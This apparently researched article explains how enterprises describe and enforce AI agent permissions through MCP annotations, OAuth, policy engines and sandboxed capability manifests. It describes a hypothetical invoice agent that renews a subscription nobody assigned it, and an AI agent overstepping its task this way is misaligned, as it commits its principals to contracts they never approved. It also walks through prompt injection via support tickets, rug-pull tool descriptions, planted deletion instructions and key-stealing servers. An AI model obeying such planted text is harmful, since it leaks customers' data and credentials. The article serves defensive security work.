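# Machine-readable permissions for AI agents and how enterprises assess them before deployment

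## What an agent's permissions are and why they are written as data

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can invoke, such as a database search or a payment. The agent's permissions define which actions it may take, on which data and within what limits. Companies write permissions as structured data because other software has to read and apply them, often many times a minute and without human supervision. A sentence in the agent's instructions such as "never refund more than $100" influences the model but cannot stop a payment. A payment service can block a refund that is too large by comparing the requested amount with the limit in a rule. Before an agent goes live, a security team has to check whether the written limits are actually enforced.

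A hypothetical company uses an agent to answer customer support tickets. The agent has four tools: `search_tickets` finds tickets, `read_customer` opens a customer's record, `issue_refund` pays money back and `send_email` emails customers. It may refund up to $100 at a time and $1,000 a day, and it may email only the address on the ticket.

### From the model to the tool

The model only produces output, which other software acts on. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where they run. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes how the agent and the model work in a cycle. The agent gives the model the available context, which for a support ticket means the customer's message, the company's instructions and the descriptions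 of the four tools. The model's output selects a tool, such as `issue_refund` with an amount of $40. The agent calls the tool and returns the result to the model as further context. The cycle repeats until the model or the agent's own logic ends it.

Anything in the model's context can steer its next choice, including a customer's message that contains instructions aimed at the agent (an attack known as prompt injection). Kasselman and colleagues therefore bar the model from access to credentials, so that it cannot leak, for example, the payment system's key.

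The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open protocol through which agents find and call tools. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted way to do this. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. The host is the application that contains the agent, and it creates a separate client to connect to each server (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026). If the support company runs separate servers for customer data, payments and email, its host runs three clients. The host keeps the full conversation, so the payments server receives the refund call and little else.

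To learn what a server offers, a client sends it a `tools/list` request. In the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, the payments server might answer with this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the original payment method",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string" },
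      "amount_usd": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"]
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": false }
}
```

The input schema lets software reject a call that lacks an order number. It could also cap `amount_usd` at 100, but a schema check covers one call at a time, so enforcing the limit of $1,000 a day requires a component that keeps a running total. The last field holds tool annotations, which are labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Nothing in the definition determines who may call the tool.

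### Authentication, authorization and enforcement

Authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorization determines what the requester may do. A principal is a person, organisation or program that a system can identify and give permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, recommends giving each agent an identity separate from those of the employees it works for. Otherwise, someone reading a log of refunds cannot tell which ones an employee issued and which ones the agent issued under the employee's name.

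*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identifies the OAuth standard as MCP's primary method for authorizing agents. Under OAuth, the agent sends a request to an authorization server, which evaluates its policy and returns an access token, a piece of data that represents the authorization. The agent then presents the token to the service it is trying to use. A token commonly names the agent, the person it acts for, the service that should accept the token, and one or more scopes, which are named permissions such as `refunds:create`.

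The token should follow least privilege, the principle that a user or program should have only the access its work requires. The support agent needs permission to create refunds but not to delete customer records. The principle is decades older than language models. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to a US government inquiry that such fundamentals still apply to agents but need adaptation.

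A scope seldom determines whether a particular refund should go through. Controlling individual refunds takes a policy engine, which decides whether to allow a proposed action, and an enforcement point, which allows or blocks the action based on that decision. NIST's *Glossary* defines the two separately. If the agent proposes a $140 refund, the enforcement point holds the call and sends the details to the engine. The engine compares the amount with the $100 limit and returns a denial, and the enforcement point drops the call. If the company installs the engine but the payments server can issue refunds without checking with it, the refund still goes out.

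### Four statements about one tool

People use the phrase "the agent's permissions" for four different statements. For `issue_refund` they would run as follows.

| Statement | Who makes it | Content for `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | The developer of the payments server | Refunds an order to the original payment method |
| What access it asks for | The developer in documentation, or the agent in a token request | The scope `refunds:create` |
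| What access the company granted | The authorization server, under company policy | A one-hour token for the payments server with the scope `refunds:create` |
| What the system enforces | The policy engine and enforcement point in front of the payment system | No refund above $100, and none that would take the day's total above $1,000 |

A tool server's description may not match what its code does. Bühler and colleagues reproduce code from a "Google Maps" MCP server whose description looks harmless. One of its functions builds a different network address from character codes and sends requests there instead of to Google. A reviewer who read only the description would have approved it. A capability manifest, a file listing the kinds of resource a tool server needs, would at least have given the reviewer something to check the code against.

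The request and the grant in the table match, but both allow more than the company intended. A token with `refunds:create` allows a $5,000 refund as well as a $50 one, because the scope is only a name. OAuth also has a more precise format, authorization details, which can describe a single permission in JSON and include an amount. The service still has to read that amount and refuse any request that exceeds it.

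MCP leaves this last step to servers and hosts. Its specification requires servers to implement access controls and makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy, but the protocol has no mechanism to make either comply. Bühler and colleagues contrast this with Android, where the operating system enforces the permissions an app declares. They observe that many MCP servers run as local processes with the agent's own operating-system privileges and no isolation. A payments server run this way might be able to read every file the agent can read, whatever its description covers.

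An agent's effective permissions are everything it can actually do, by any path open to it. If someone has left a payment key in a file on the harness's machine, and the agent can read and use it, the effective permissions include refunds of any size. The blast radius is the harm that is still possible with the enforced controls in place. With both refund limits in force and no other path to the money, a manipulated support agent can still send ten $100 refunds a day to people who are owed nothing.

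### Why permissions fixed at installation fit badly

Users grant some phone permissions once, at installation, by accepting a list of what the app needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that this assumes somebody knows beforehand which resources the program will use. An agent's behaviour develops at run time from the user's request and whatever the tools return.

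Suppose a customer reports that a parcel arrived crushed. Settling the claim may require the carrier's delivery record, which none of the support agent's four tools can reach. The company could have given the agent access to the carrier's system from the start, though the agent would rarely need it. If the company left that access out, the agent fails on this ticket unless it can request access during the task, which is called step-up authorization.

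Asking a person every time also has drawbacks. Phone apps can prompt for each permission because they need only a handful, such as access to the user's location. An agent that books a flight may need a name, a date of birth, travel dates and a credit card, and Wu and colleagues argue that constant prompts would defeat the purpose of automation and tire people into approving. Granting everything in advance avoids the prompts, but it violates least privilege and leaves a malicious tool or file more to exploit. Wu and colleagues still see a use for install-time permissions in managing an agent's OAuth connections to other services.

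Their argument has less force against an agent as narrow as this one. The company can and should list its four tools and two spending limits in advance, but it cannot list which customer record or refund a given ticket will justify. Fixed permissions can therefore set the outer limits, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what to allow within them. Booth and colleagues ask the public the general question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, the actions it will need. The agent may also carry out a predictable task in a way nobody planned for. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that agents can try several paths to a goal and, given broad access, use tools or data that nobody expected.

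OpenAI's guide shows what can go wrong inside the boundary by comparing three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks the invoice against the purchase order and the vendor record, and escalates anything odd. Conventional software applies predefined rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. In the example, the agent notices that a document-signing subscription needed for invoice processing is about to lapse, so it tries to renew it. The company permits payments to this vendor, and the amount is under the limit, so every component allows its own step. But renewal means entering into a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

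The case is hypothetical, and a company that had anticipated it could have written a rule limiting payments to approved purchase orders. A conventional program halts even without that rule, because renewal is not one of its predefined actions. If an agent has a general payment tool and the rule-writer missed the case, the payment goes through. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to the assigned task and requiring independent approval before any new commitment.

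The support agent could make the same mistake with less money, for example by sending $90 as a goodwill gesture to an angry customer who threatens to leave. The amount is within both limits, but the company never decided to make goodwill payments. To catch this, a rule would have to test both the amount and a fact about the order, such as whether an approved return exists.

### Three senses of "dynamic"

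Permission metadata is structured data that describes what a tool does, the access it needs or the access someone has granted. No standard is named "dynamic permissions metadata", and writers who call such data dynamic may mean any of three things.

Machine-readable permissions may mean that an agent discovers tool descriptions at run time. A support agent's developers don't have to build in the definition of `issue_refund`, because the client can fetch it with `tools/list`. Model Context Protocol allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so the list might omit the refund tool if the client's token lacks `refunds:create`. The server still has to check the token on each call, because a caller can guess the name of a tool that wasn't listed.

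"Dynamic" can also describe permissions that change with the task or the state of the system. The agent may refund $60 at nine in the morning, but the same refund would exceed the daily limit at four in the afternoon if $960 has already been paid out. The address it may email changes with every ticket. Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotations do not track these changes, and MCP's interest group on annotations still lists as an open question whether to add annotations that change between calls.

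The remaining sense concerns descriptions that change when someone updates a tool. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a connector that could only read data when the company approved it but gains a write action in a later version. The change can also be hostile, as in what Bühler and colleagues call a rug pull attack, where a server behaves well until users trust it and then alters a tool's description. In their example, a weather tool's description changes after the third call and instructs the agent to read a configuration file and retrieve API keys. An MCP server that supports change notifications should send one to subscribed clients when its tool list changes, but the notification doesn't specify what changed. The client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the previous one, and a hostile server may not send a notification.

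No single standard covers all three. MCP handles discovery and gives notice of some changes, OAuth carries grants, and the AuthZEN specification standardizes how software communicates with an external policy engine. The rules have no common format. Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy model and its document format out of their framework and advise against standardizing them there, arguing that policy depends too much on each deployment's risks and regulations. They ask only that companies keep policy in a form that people can version and review and that every component evaluates consistently. An IETF working group has since adopted their text and replaced it with its own draft. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page for a NIST project on the same problem, still lists the project as soliciting comments. For now, the support company can take its tool definitions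 from MCP and its tokens from OAuth, but it has to write the $1,000 rule in the language its policy engine accepts.

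## Labelling what each tool does

The `annotations` field in an MCP tool definition can hold four true-or-false labels about the tool's behaviour. The March 2025 revision of MCP added them, mainly so that a client could decide before a call whether to ask a person for confirmation. All four are optional, and each has a default that applies if the developer omits it.

| Label | Meaning when true | Default | What a client can do with it |
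|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing in its environment | false | If true, skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add to them | true | If true, show a warning before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | If true, retry after a failure |
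| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | If true, check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows the pessimistic defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The definition of `issue_refund` shown earlier sets only `readOnlyHint` to false, so the client uses the defaults for the other three hints, which are about right for a refund.

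### The support agent's labels

An honest developer might label the four tools like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_tickets` | true | false | true | false |
| `read_customer` | true | false | true | false |
| `issue_refund` | false | true | false | true |
| `send_email` | false | true | false | true |

Suppose the client runs read-only tools unattended and requires an employee's approval for everything else. A customer reports a crushed parcel worth $40. The agent finds the ticket and opens the customer's record without interruption, but `issue_refund` and `send_email` each need approval. Without labels, all four calls would need it. A $5,000 refund would carry the same label as the $40 one, because a label describes the tool and not the amount.

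Some of these entries are debatable. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and a refund adds a payment record without overwriting anything. A developer could therefore set `destructiveHint` to false in good faith, and a client that prompts only for destructive tools would issue refunds without human approval. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a stricter rule in the source code of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex CLI skips the prompt only if a tool is non-destructive and also either is read-only or does not reach external systems. The refund tool is not read-only and reaches a payment network, so Codex CLI would still prompt for approval.

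The `openWorldHint` on `search_tickets` is harder to set. The company owns the ticket database, which suggests `false`, but customers wrote the tickets. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog says that "external" can mean outside the corporate network or beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. It advises treating anything external as a possible source of untrusted content. Under that advice, the developer should have set the hint to `true`.

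The idempotence label matters when the payments server times out. The label is set to false, so the client should not retry automatically, as that could issue the refund twice. The client still can't find out whether the first refund went through. Trofimov and Novikov (2026) point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* that the label supplies no idempotency key (an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request) and that none of the four labels offers a way to check an earlier call's outcome.

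### What an unverified label is worth

Whoever runs a server can label a file-deleting tool read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but asked what a client could do with a flag it knew to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer answered that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The specification is a compromise in which every annotation is a hint, clients distrust hints by default, and each client decides how much to rely on a given server's hints.

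The downside of Hosmer's rule is limited to extra prompts for tools that really are harmless. A client that ignores a label falls back on the default, which already treats the tool as destructive and open to the outside. A warning from an untrusted server therefore wouldn't change a careful client's behaviour. Only reassuring labels would, and those are the ones an attacker would falsify.

So a client can rely on a label only as far as it has reason to trust the server. The support company can vouch for the labels on its payments server because it wrote the server itself. Most clients treat other people's servers as trusted once they are installed and draw no further distinctions, according to the Model Context Protocol post.

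Connector directories provide some outside checking of these labels. Anthropic requires a title and the applicable hint on every tool and rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing. Missing annotations account for 30% of its rejections, according to an Anthropic support page. OpenAI also lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection, and one developer's forum post, *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, quotes a notice that the labels did not appear to match the tools' behaviour. But by default, Anthropic lists a connector after an automated scan, and reviewers test each tool only if the connector is picked for closer review. Anthropic's directory also excludes connectors that transfer money, so the company's payments server probably wouldn't qualify.

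Labels are more useful as one input to a policy engine, which can compare them with other facts. Suppose the customer-data server labels its `read_customer` tool read-only, and the company has given that server a database account that can only read. The label matches the account's permissions, so the engine allows the call. If an outside server offers an `export_customers` tool with the same label, the engine has nothing to check the label against and can hold the call for a person to review.

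In the first case, the database account alone prevents writes. The label still saves somebody from classifying every tool by hand, which starts to matter when a company connects hundreds of them, and it lets one rule cover tools that nobody has looked at yet. But when safety depends on a label being true, the Model Context Protocol post recommends a control that can enforce it, such as a sandbox or a network restriction.

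### Risk from tools in combination

Accurately labelled tools can still pose a serious danger when combined. Suppose an attacker opens a support ticket that instructs the agent to look up another customer and reply with that person's address and order history. `search_tickets` brings the instruction into the model's context. If the model follows it, `read_customer` fetches the record and `send_email` sends it to the email address on the ticket. The rule that the agent may email only that address doesn't prevent this, because the address belongs to the attacker.

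An agent has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate outward. A single prompt injection can then be enough to steal data. The Model Context Protocol post describes a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Calendar access alone would not have allowed the attack. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on everything connected in a session, and a label on one tool can't describe it.

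A client can treat a session as tainted once untrusted text has entered it. A reader of Willison's newsletter proposed labelling the three capabilities and having the software block any tainted sequence of actions that would combine all three. For the support agent, the client would set one flag when `search_tickets` returns customers' text and another when `read_customer` returns a record. If both flags are set, the client would block any outward call or ask an employee before making it. The flags should stay set until the client clears the model's context, because the planted text can influence any later step.

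The existing labels provide only part of the information this needs. None of them marks private data, and `openWorldHint` covers both receiving outside content and sending data out. With the labels in the table above, the client wouldn't even set the first flag, because the developer marked `search_tickets` as closed.

The rule is also too broad for customer support. Almost every ticket involves reading a customer's message, opening a record and sending a reply, so nearly every session would end in an approval request. A better rule would hold the reply for approval only if the agent had opened a record belonging to someone other than the ticket's author. The client would have to check the arguments and results of each call to apply this rule.

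The host has to track these flags because each server receives only its own calls. MCP's July 28, 2026 revision also removed sessions from the protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's announcement of the release candidate, so there is no shared protocol session to attach the flags to.

Removing one of the three capabilities is sometimes easier. GitHub's MCP server has a "Lockdown mode" for public repositories that hides content written by anyone without push access, so an agent reading issues sees only what trusted collaborators wrote (GitHub, 2025). This wouldn't work for a support agent, which has to read messages from strangers.

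### How many tools have labels, and which clients use them

Estimates of how many tools are labelled depend heavily on which servers the researchers sampled. Trofimov and Novikov queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry in July 2026 and collected 98,291 tools, of which 74.0% had at least one of the four labels set. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and fully labelled all of them. Without that publisher, the share with at least one label falls to 52.8%.

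Annotations seem to be less common on servers that users install locally. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 such packages at random, got 195 to start, and found no annotations on 58.8% of their 2,766 tools. No server had annotations on only some of its tools (72 had them on all, 122 on none), so the missing annotations seem to come from developers who don't use the feature at all rather than from oversights on particular tools. In another sample, *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

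Trofimov and Novikov found that only 3.1% of tools explicitly declare a destructive operation. More tools than that may be destructive, because a tool without the label is also treated as destructive if the client applies the default.

Most clients don't use these labels to decide when to ask for approval. Yao and colleagues examined 41 open-source hosts and software kits for building agents and found that 32 had no approval step by default. Marking a tool destructive changed nothing in 39 of the 41, because they either prompted regardless of the label or ignored it. Codex CLI was the only one that based the decision mainly on annotations. VS Code prompts unless a tool is marked read-only. The study covers default settings, and users or application developers can turn approval on. Among closed products, Anthropic says that Claude can run read-only tools without confirmation and require it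 for destructive ones, depending on the settings.

Yao and colleagues also ran live tests with a small server whose `delete_note` tool was labelled destructive. They asked agents to delete one note, and in another tool's output they planted an instruction to delete a second note. They tested five low-cost models in four agent-building kits. One model never attempted the planted deletion. When the label was the only safeguard, the other four attempted it 180 times in total, and every attempt succeeded.

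At present, 60.7% of the pairings between a destructive tool and one of 25 applications have no enforced human approval. Yao and colleagues calculate that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the specification's defaults and prompted the user unless a label marked the tool read-only or non-destructive. The prompts would also interrupt users much more often. Among tools that the researchers' scanner flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairings that require the user to answer a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

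According to the Model Context Protocol post, people who build autonomous agents tend to see such prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead, while enterprises want more labels than exist. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations. The nearest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which limits its server to tools that read, and about 17% of users had enabled it. This mode runs on the server, so it works regardless of what the client does with labels.

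### Do the labels match the tools?

The 5.4% that would remain unapproved is a rough measure of false reassurance. These are destructive tools that are labelled read-only or non-destructive and whose servers don't ask for confirmation either. Including the destructive tools that the scanner missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%.

Developers may have chosen some of those labels in good faith. Yao and colleagues count sending a message or moving money as destructive, but a developer who follows MCP's distinction could call either one additive. When Yao and colleagues checked their results against human annotators, they also found that the language models classifying the tools had counted some reversible actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive. The reason for a label hardly matters to a security team, because a client that trusts the label will skip the prompt regardless.

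Research on written descriptions supports the same conclusion. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers with the tools' code. A language model checked each pair for agreement, then separately for disagreement, and a third query settled conflicts. On 400 manually checked examples, 96% of the mismatches the method reported were real, and it found 97% of the mismatches present.

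The method found mismatches in 9.93% of the tools, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Most involved functions that were missing or different from the description, but about a quarter were undeclared side effects. One tool was described as converting a PDF locally but uploaded it to an outside service. Another was described as asking for the user's approval before placing an order on a cryptocurrency exchange, but its code placed the order without asking. Shi and colleagues did not test the four labels, so these figures don't measure how often the labels are wrong. But the same developers write the descriptions and the labels, and MCP doesn't verify either.

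### Labels worked out at run time

A fixed label has to cover the worst thing a tool can do. If one `manage_files` tool can both read and delete, its developer has to mark it destructive, and the client then prompts the user even for a read. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposes that the client send the tool's name and intended arguments in a `tools/resolve` request before calling it. The server would return the tool's definition with labels for that particular call, so a read would be labelled read-only. If a server doesn't support the request, the client would use the fixed labels.

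This would reduce unnecessary prompts, but the client would still have to trust the server's description of its own tools. A malicious server could describe a deletion as a read. One reviewer also noted that the returned definition repeats the input schema, and if the schema has changed, the arguments the client just sent may no longer be valid. Anthropic's directory avoids the original problem by requiring developers to split such a tool in two. The support agent's tools are already split that way, so the agent would gain little from SEP-1862.

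It would gain more from SEP-1913, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI to label results as well as tools. A server could label each item of returned data as private or as coming from outside, and the labels would stay with the data as the agent passed it on. A ticket search could then distinguish a customer's message from an employee's internal note, which would provide much of the information that session tainting lacks. *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, submitted by kapil8811, is an experimental implementation that had not yet been accepted in April 2026.

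Neither proposal has become part of MCP. SEP-1862 gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026, and the July copy of the MCP annotation group's charter still describes both proposals as drafts. The charter lists six competing proposals for changing annotations, and the group can only make recommendations about them. The announcement of MCP's July revision mentions no new tool annotations.

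A company that runs both the server and the client doesn't have to wait. MCP tools have a `_meta` field for custom data, so the support company could add an entry such as `com.example/reads-private-data` to `read_customer` and program its own client to act on it. Off-the-shelf clients would ignore the entry.

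## Declaring the resources a tool server may reach

A tool annotation describes what a call does but does not restrict the program that carries it out. A capability manifest lists the resources, such as files or network access, that the whole tool server may use, and software on the host machine can block everything else. A developer therefore gains less by lying in an enforced manifest than in an annotation. A false "read-only" annotation can let a destructive tool skip the approval prompt, whereas a server that omits network access from its enforced manifest cannot reach the network. A dishonest developer must instead request more access than the server needs, and a reviewer can see that request in the manifest.

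AgentBound, by Bühler and colleagues, adapts Android's enforced app permissions to MCP. It combines a manifest format, a generator that drafts manifests from a server's source code, and an enforcement engine, AgentBox, that runs each server in a container.

### A vocabulary adapted from Android and macOS

A manifest needs a fixed list of terms, or every developer would describe file access differently. Bühler and colleagues began by extracting 16 uses of AI agents, including customer support, legal drafting and robotics, from 11 research papers. They divided each use into technical actions and matched every action to the nearest Android permission. For example, fetching a web page corresponds to Android's `INTERNET` permission.

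MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the researchers then compared the list with macOS's permission system. They dropped permissions tied to phone hardware, such as body sensors, and merged precise and approximate location into one. They also added the clipboard, process control and environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program and where developers often keep API keys. None of the 16 uses had called for these three, but a system that blocks everything undeclared needs a permission for each resource a server might legitimately use. The final list has 18 capabilities.

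| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Files | Read, write, delete |
| System | Read environment variables, set them, run commands, control other processes |
| Network | Outgoing connections, incoming connections, Bluetooth |
| Peripherals | Camera, microphone, speaker, screen capture |
| Other | Location, notifications, read the clipboard, write to it |

To look for gaps, the researchers had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers, once with these terms and once with Android's full set. In the Android version, a few manifests mistakenly included permissions for text messages, the camera or precise location. Those servers ran commands to control a phone attached to the computer, and `mcp.ac.system.exec` already covers running commands, so the vocabulary had no gap there. But the term doesn't show what the commands do, which might be placing a phone call or deleting a directory.

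### From a manifest to a running server

The support company's payments server has to contact a payment processor and read the key that the processor issued. It needs no local files. Its manifest could be as short as this (the field names are illustrative):

```json
{
  "description": "Issues refunds through the company's payment processor",
  "capabilities": [
    "mcp.ac.network.client",
    "mcp.ac.system.env.read"
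  ]
}
```

As it stands, the manifest would let the server contact any address on the internet and read every environment variable. AgentBound therefore requires specific values before the server starts. These limit the network capability to one host, such as `api.payments.example`, and the environment capability to one variable, `PAYMENTS_API_KEY`. A server that uses files would need a directory and a choice between read-only and read-write access.

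The user approves these values in a consent dialog. If the agent requests something the manifest doesn't cover, such as a directory for the payments server, AgentBox aborts. Developers can write fixed values into the manifest itself, which suits a server that contacts only one host. Values that change between runs need consent on each run. The dialog appears when a server starts rather than at every call, so it should tire users less than the constant prompts that Wu and colleagues warned about.

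AgentBox then starts the server inside a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files and network connection. The server begins with no privileges. AgentBox makes the approved directories visible inside the container and sets the approved variables. The container installs the server's package from a public registry, looks up the network addresses of the approved hosts, adds firewall rules for them and blocks all other traffic. The server's code needs no changes.

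This arrangement has several weaknesses. The firewall filters by IP address, so approving one URL also permits every other page on that host and any other site at the same address. The network is still open during installation, when packages can run their own code. So far, only files, environment variables and the network have fine-grained controls. Access to a camera or microphone would have to be allowed or blocked entirely, and Windows support would need separate work.

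Most of the protection comes from the concrete values the user approves, such as a specific host. The "Google Maps" server described earlier, which secretly contacts a different address, also needs `mcp.ac.network.client` for its legitimate calls, so the capability alone would not stop it. AgentBox blocks the attack because the hidden address isn't the one host the user approved. Capabilities alone also do little to distinguish servers, because many need the same ones. Of the 296 servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access, 79.6% read environment variables, 74.1% read files and 49.3% wrote them.

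Later designs put more of this detail in the manifest. *SkillGuard* (2026) describes manifests for agent skills, packages that extend what an agent can do. Each entry can restrict a capability to certain directories or rule out certain commands. SkillGuard also grades permissions by risk, so that reading source code counts as "normal", starting a process as "dangerous" and changing the agent's own permission settings as "system".

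### How well software writes the manifests

Thousands of MCP servers already exist without manifests, and their developers have little reason to write them. AgentBound's generator is meant to write manifests so that developers only have to review them. GPT-5 mini reads a server's code and documentation and drafts five manifests, with a reason for each capability. GPT-5 then merges the drafts into one, and a validity check rejects any term outside the vocabulary. The drafts tended to list too many capabilities, and merging them removed most of the extras.

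Bühler and colleagues selected the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and obtained 296 of them. Generating manifests for all 296 in both vocabularies cost $99.25.

To measure the generator's accuracy, two of the researchers each read the code of 24 servers and wrote the manifests by hand. The evaluation covers 17 capabilities, one fewer than the published list, so there were 816 yes-or-no judgements across the 48 servers. The generator agreed with the researchers on 787 of them, or 96.4%. The two manifests were identical for 28 servers and differed on at most four capabilities for the rest.

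Most of those judgements were easy, because hardly any server needs Bluetooth or a microphone. In the larger sample, servers average fewer than three of the four most common capabilities, and most of the others are rare. A generator that answered "no" every time would probably have matched about four-fifths of the judgements.

The generator and the human disagreed on 29 capabilities, of which the generator missed 23 that the human had listed and added six that the human had not. It is fortunate that most of the errors were omissions, because a missing capability makes the server fail, so somebody notices and fixes the manifest, while an unnecessary one leaves access open without causing symptoms. The paper also reports that the generator found 96% of the needed capabilities (a recall of 0.96). That is hard to reconcile with 23 misses, since each server would have to need about twelve capabilities,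 so the raw counts are a better guide. The human manifests may also contain errors, because only one person read each server.

The researchers also asked the developers of 96 servers to check the generated manifests. Seventeen accepted them as correct and complete, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and 71 (about 74%) never replied. The headline figure of 80.9% accuracy is the 17 acceptances divided by the 21 final verdicts. If three developers had answered differently, that figure would have changed by about 14 percentage points, and the developers who replied may not be representative of the whole group.

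None of the developers reported a missing capability, which the researchers count as perfect recall. But the other comparison found 23 omissions, so some developers may not have checked very closely. Among the developers who objected, one pointed out that the server only called online services and didn't need to read local files. Another wanted to limit access to environment variables to the ones the server used. AgentBound does this when it requests concrete values.

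Software can also propose those values. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes MCP-FSD, a program that tests MCP servers for flaws in how they handle files. It infers which directories a tool needs from the server's launch settings and the tool's input schema, description and source code. MCP-FSD gives the tool read-write access to its working directory and read-only access to its program files and the system files it requires. It then makes a harmless call to check that the tool still works within those limits. A security team could use the same check on any manifest.

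### Which attacks the container stopped

Bühler and colleagues wrote a malicious server that steals SSH private keys, the files that let a user log in to other machines. Without a sandbox, the server read a key and sent it out. With the network blocked, it could read the key but not send it. With file access restricted as well, it couldn't open the key at all.

In a test on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections, AgentBox stopped nine of the attacks, counting a combined attack that it could block only in part.

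| Attack | Stopped? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A maps server and a weather server secretly contact a different address | Yes | The user had not approved the address |
| A tool's description tells the agent to read confidential files | Yes | The files lie outside the approved directories |
| A description turns malicious after the third call | Yes | The attack needs a system resource that nobody approved |
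| A server exposes files or a command shell | Yes | The container limits both |
| A time server's description tells the model to send cryptocurrency through the attacker's wallet | No | Another server makes the transfer, through an endpoint it may use |
| An attacker slips commands into a database query | No | The server needs its database |
| Planted instructions change only what the model writes | No | The attack touches no system resource |

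These tests show that the mechanism works when the limits are set correctly. One of the testers gave consent, and the researchers wrote the manifests for ten of the 14 servers by hand during testing. A hurried employee who approved access to an entire home directory would get much less protection.

The cryptocurrency attack matters most for the support agent. Only the wallet address in the request was wrong, and sending a harmful parameter to a permitted destination does not violate any declared limit. If a planted instruction leads the agent to refund $5,000 to a stranger, the payments server contacts `api.payments.example` just as it would for a $40 refund, and the firewall allows the connection because the address is approved. An email to the wrong person would likewise pass through the approved mail server. The manifest cannot express limits on amounts or recipients, so the company has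 to enforce them in its policy engine or in the payment service.

The container limits what a compromised server can do. If someone inserts code into the payments server that copies `PAYMENTS_API_KEY` to an outside address, a policy engine that checks refund requests would not detect this, but AgentBox would block the connection. AgentBox could still fail if the attacker exploited a flaw in Docker or in the Linux features that isolate the container.

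The sandbox adds little delay. On average, it added 0.6 milliseconds to an operation such as reading a file on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on a Debian Linux machine. Starting a server took about 90 to 430 milliseconds longer, depending on the server and the machine, not counting the time to download and install the package. A server normally starts once per session, and a single call to the language model takes far longer than any of these delays.

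### What a website can ask of visiting agents

The support company can put its own servers in containers, but it has no such control over other people's agents that visit its website. Many site owners block everything that looks automated. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose a file called `agent-permissions.json`, in which site owners state which interactions they accept and on what terms. Cooperative agents could then follow those terms, and sites could focus on blocking the rest.

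Suppose the company lets customers' own agents file refund claims through its website. Part of its file might look like this:

```json
{
  "resource_rules": [
    {
      "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#refund-claim",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "human_in_the_loop": true,
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 10, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      }
    }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
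    {
      "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "File a claim for an order the user did not place."
    }
  ]
}
```

A resource rule governs an action (the verb) on part of a page. The selector identifies that part, here the refund form, in the notation web designers use to style page elements. An agent may submit the form if a person confirms it first, up to ten times an hour. Other rules could forbid clicking a button, cap simultaneous requests or restrict an action to certain times of day.

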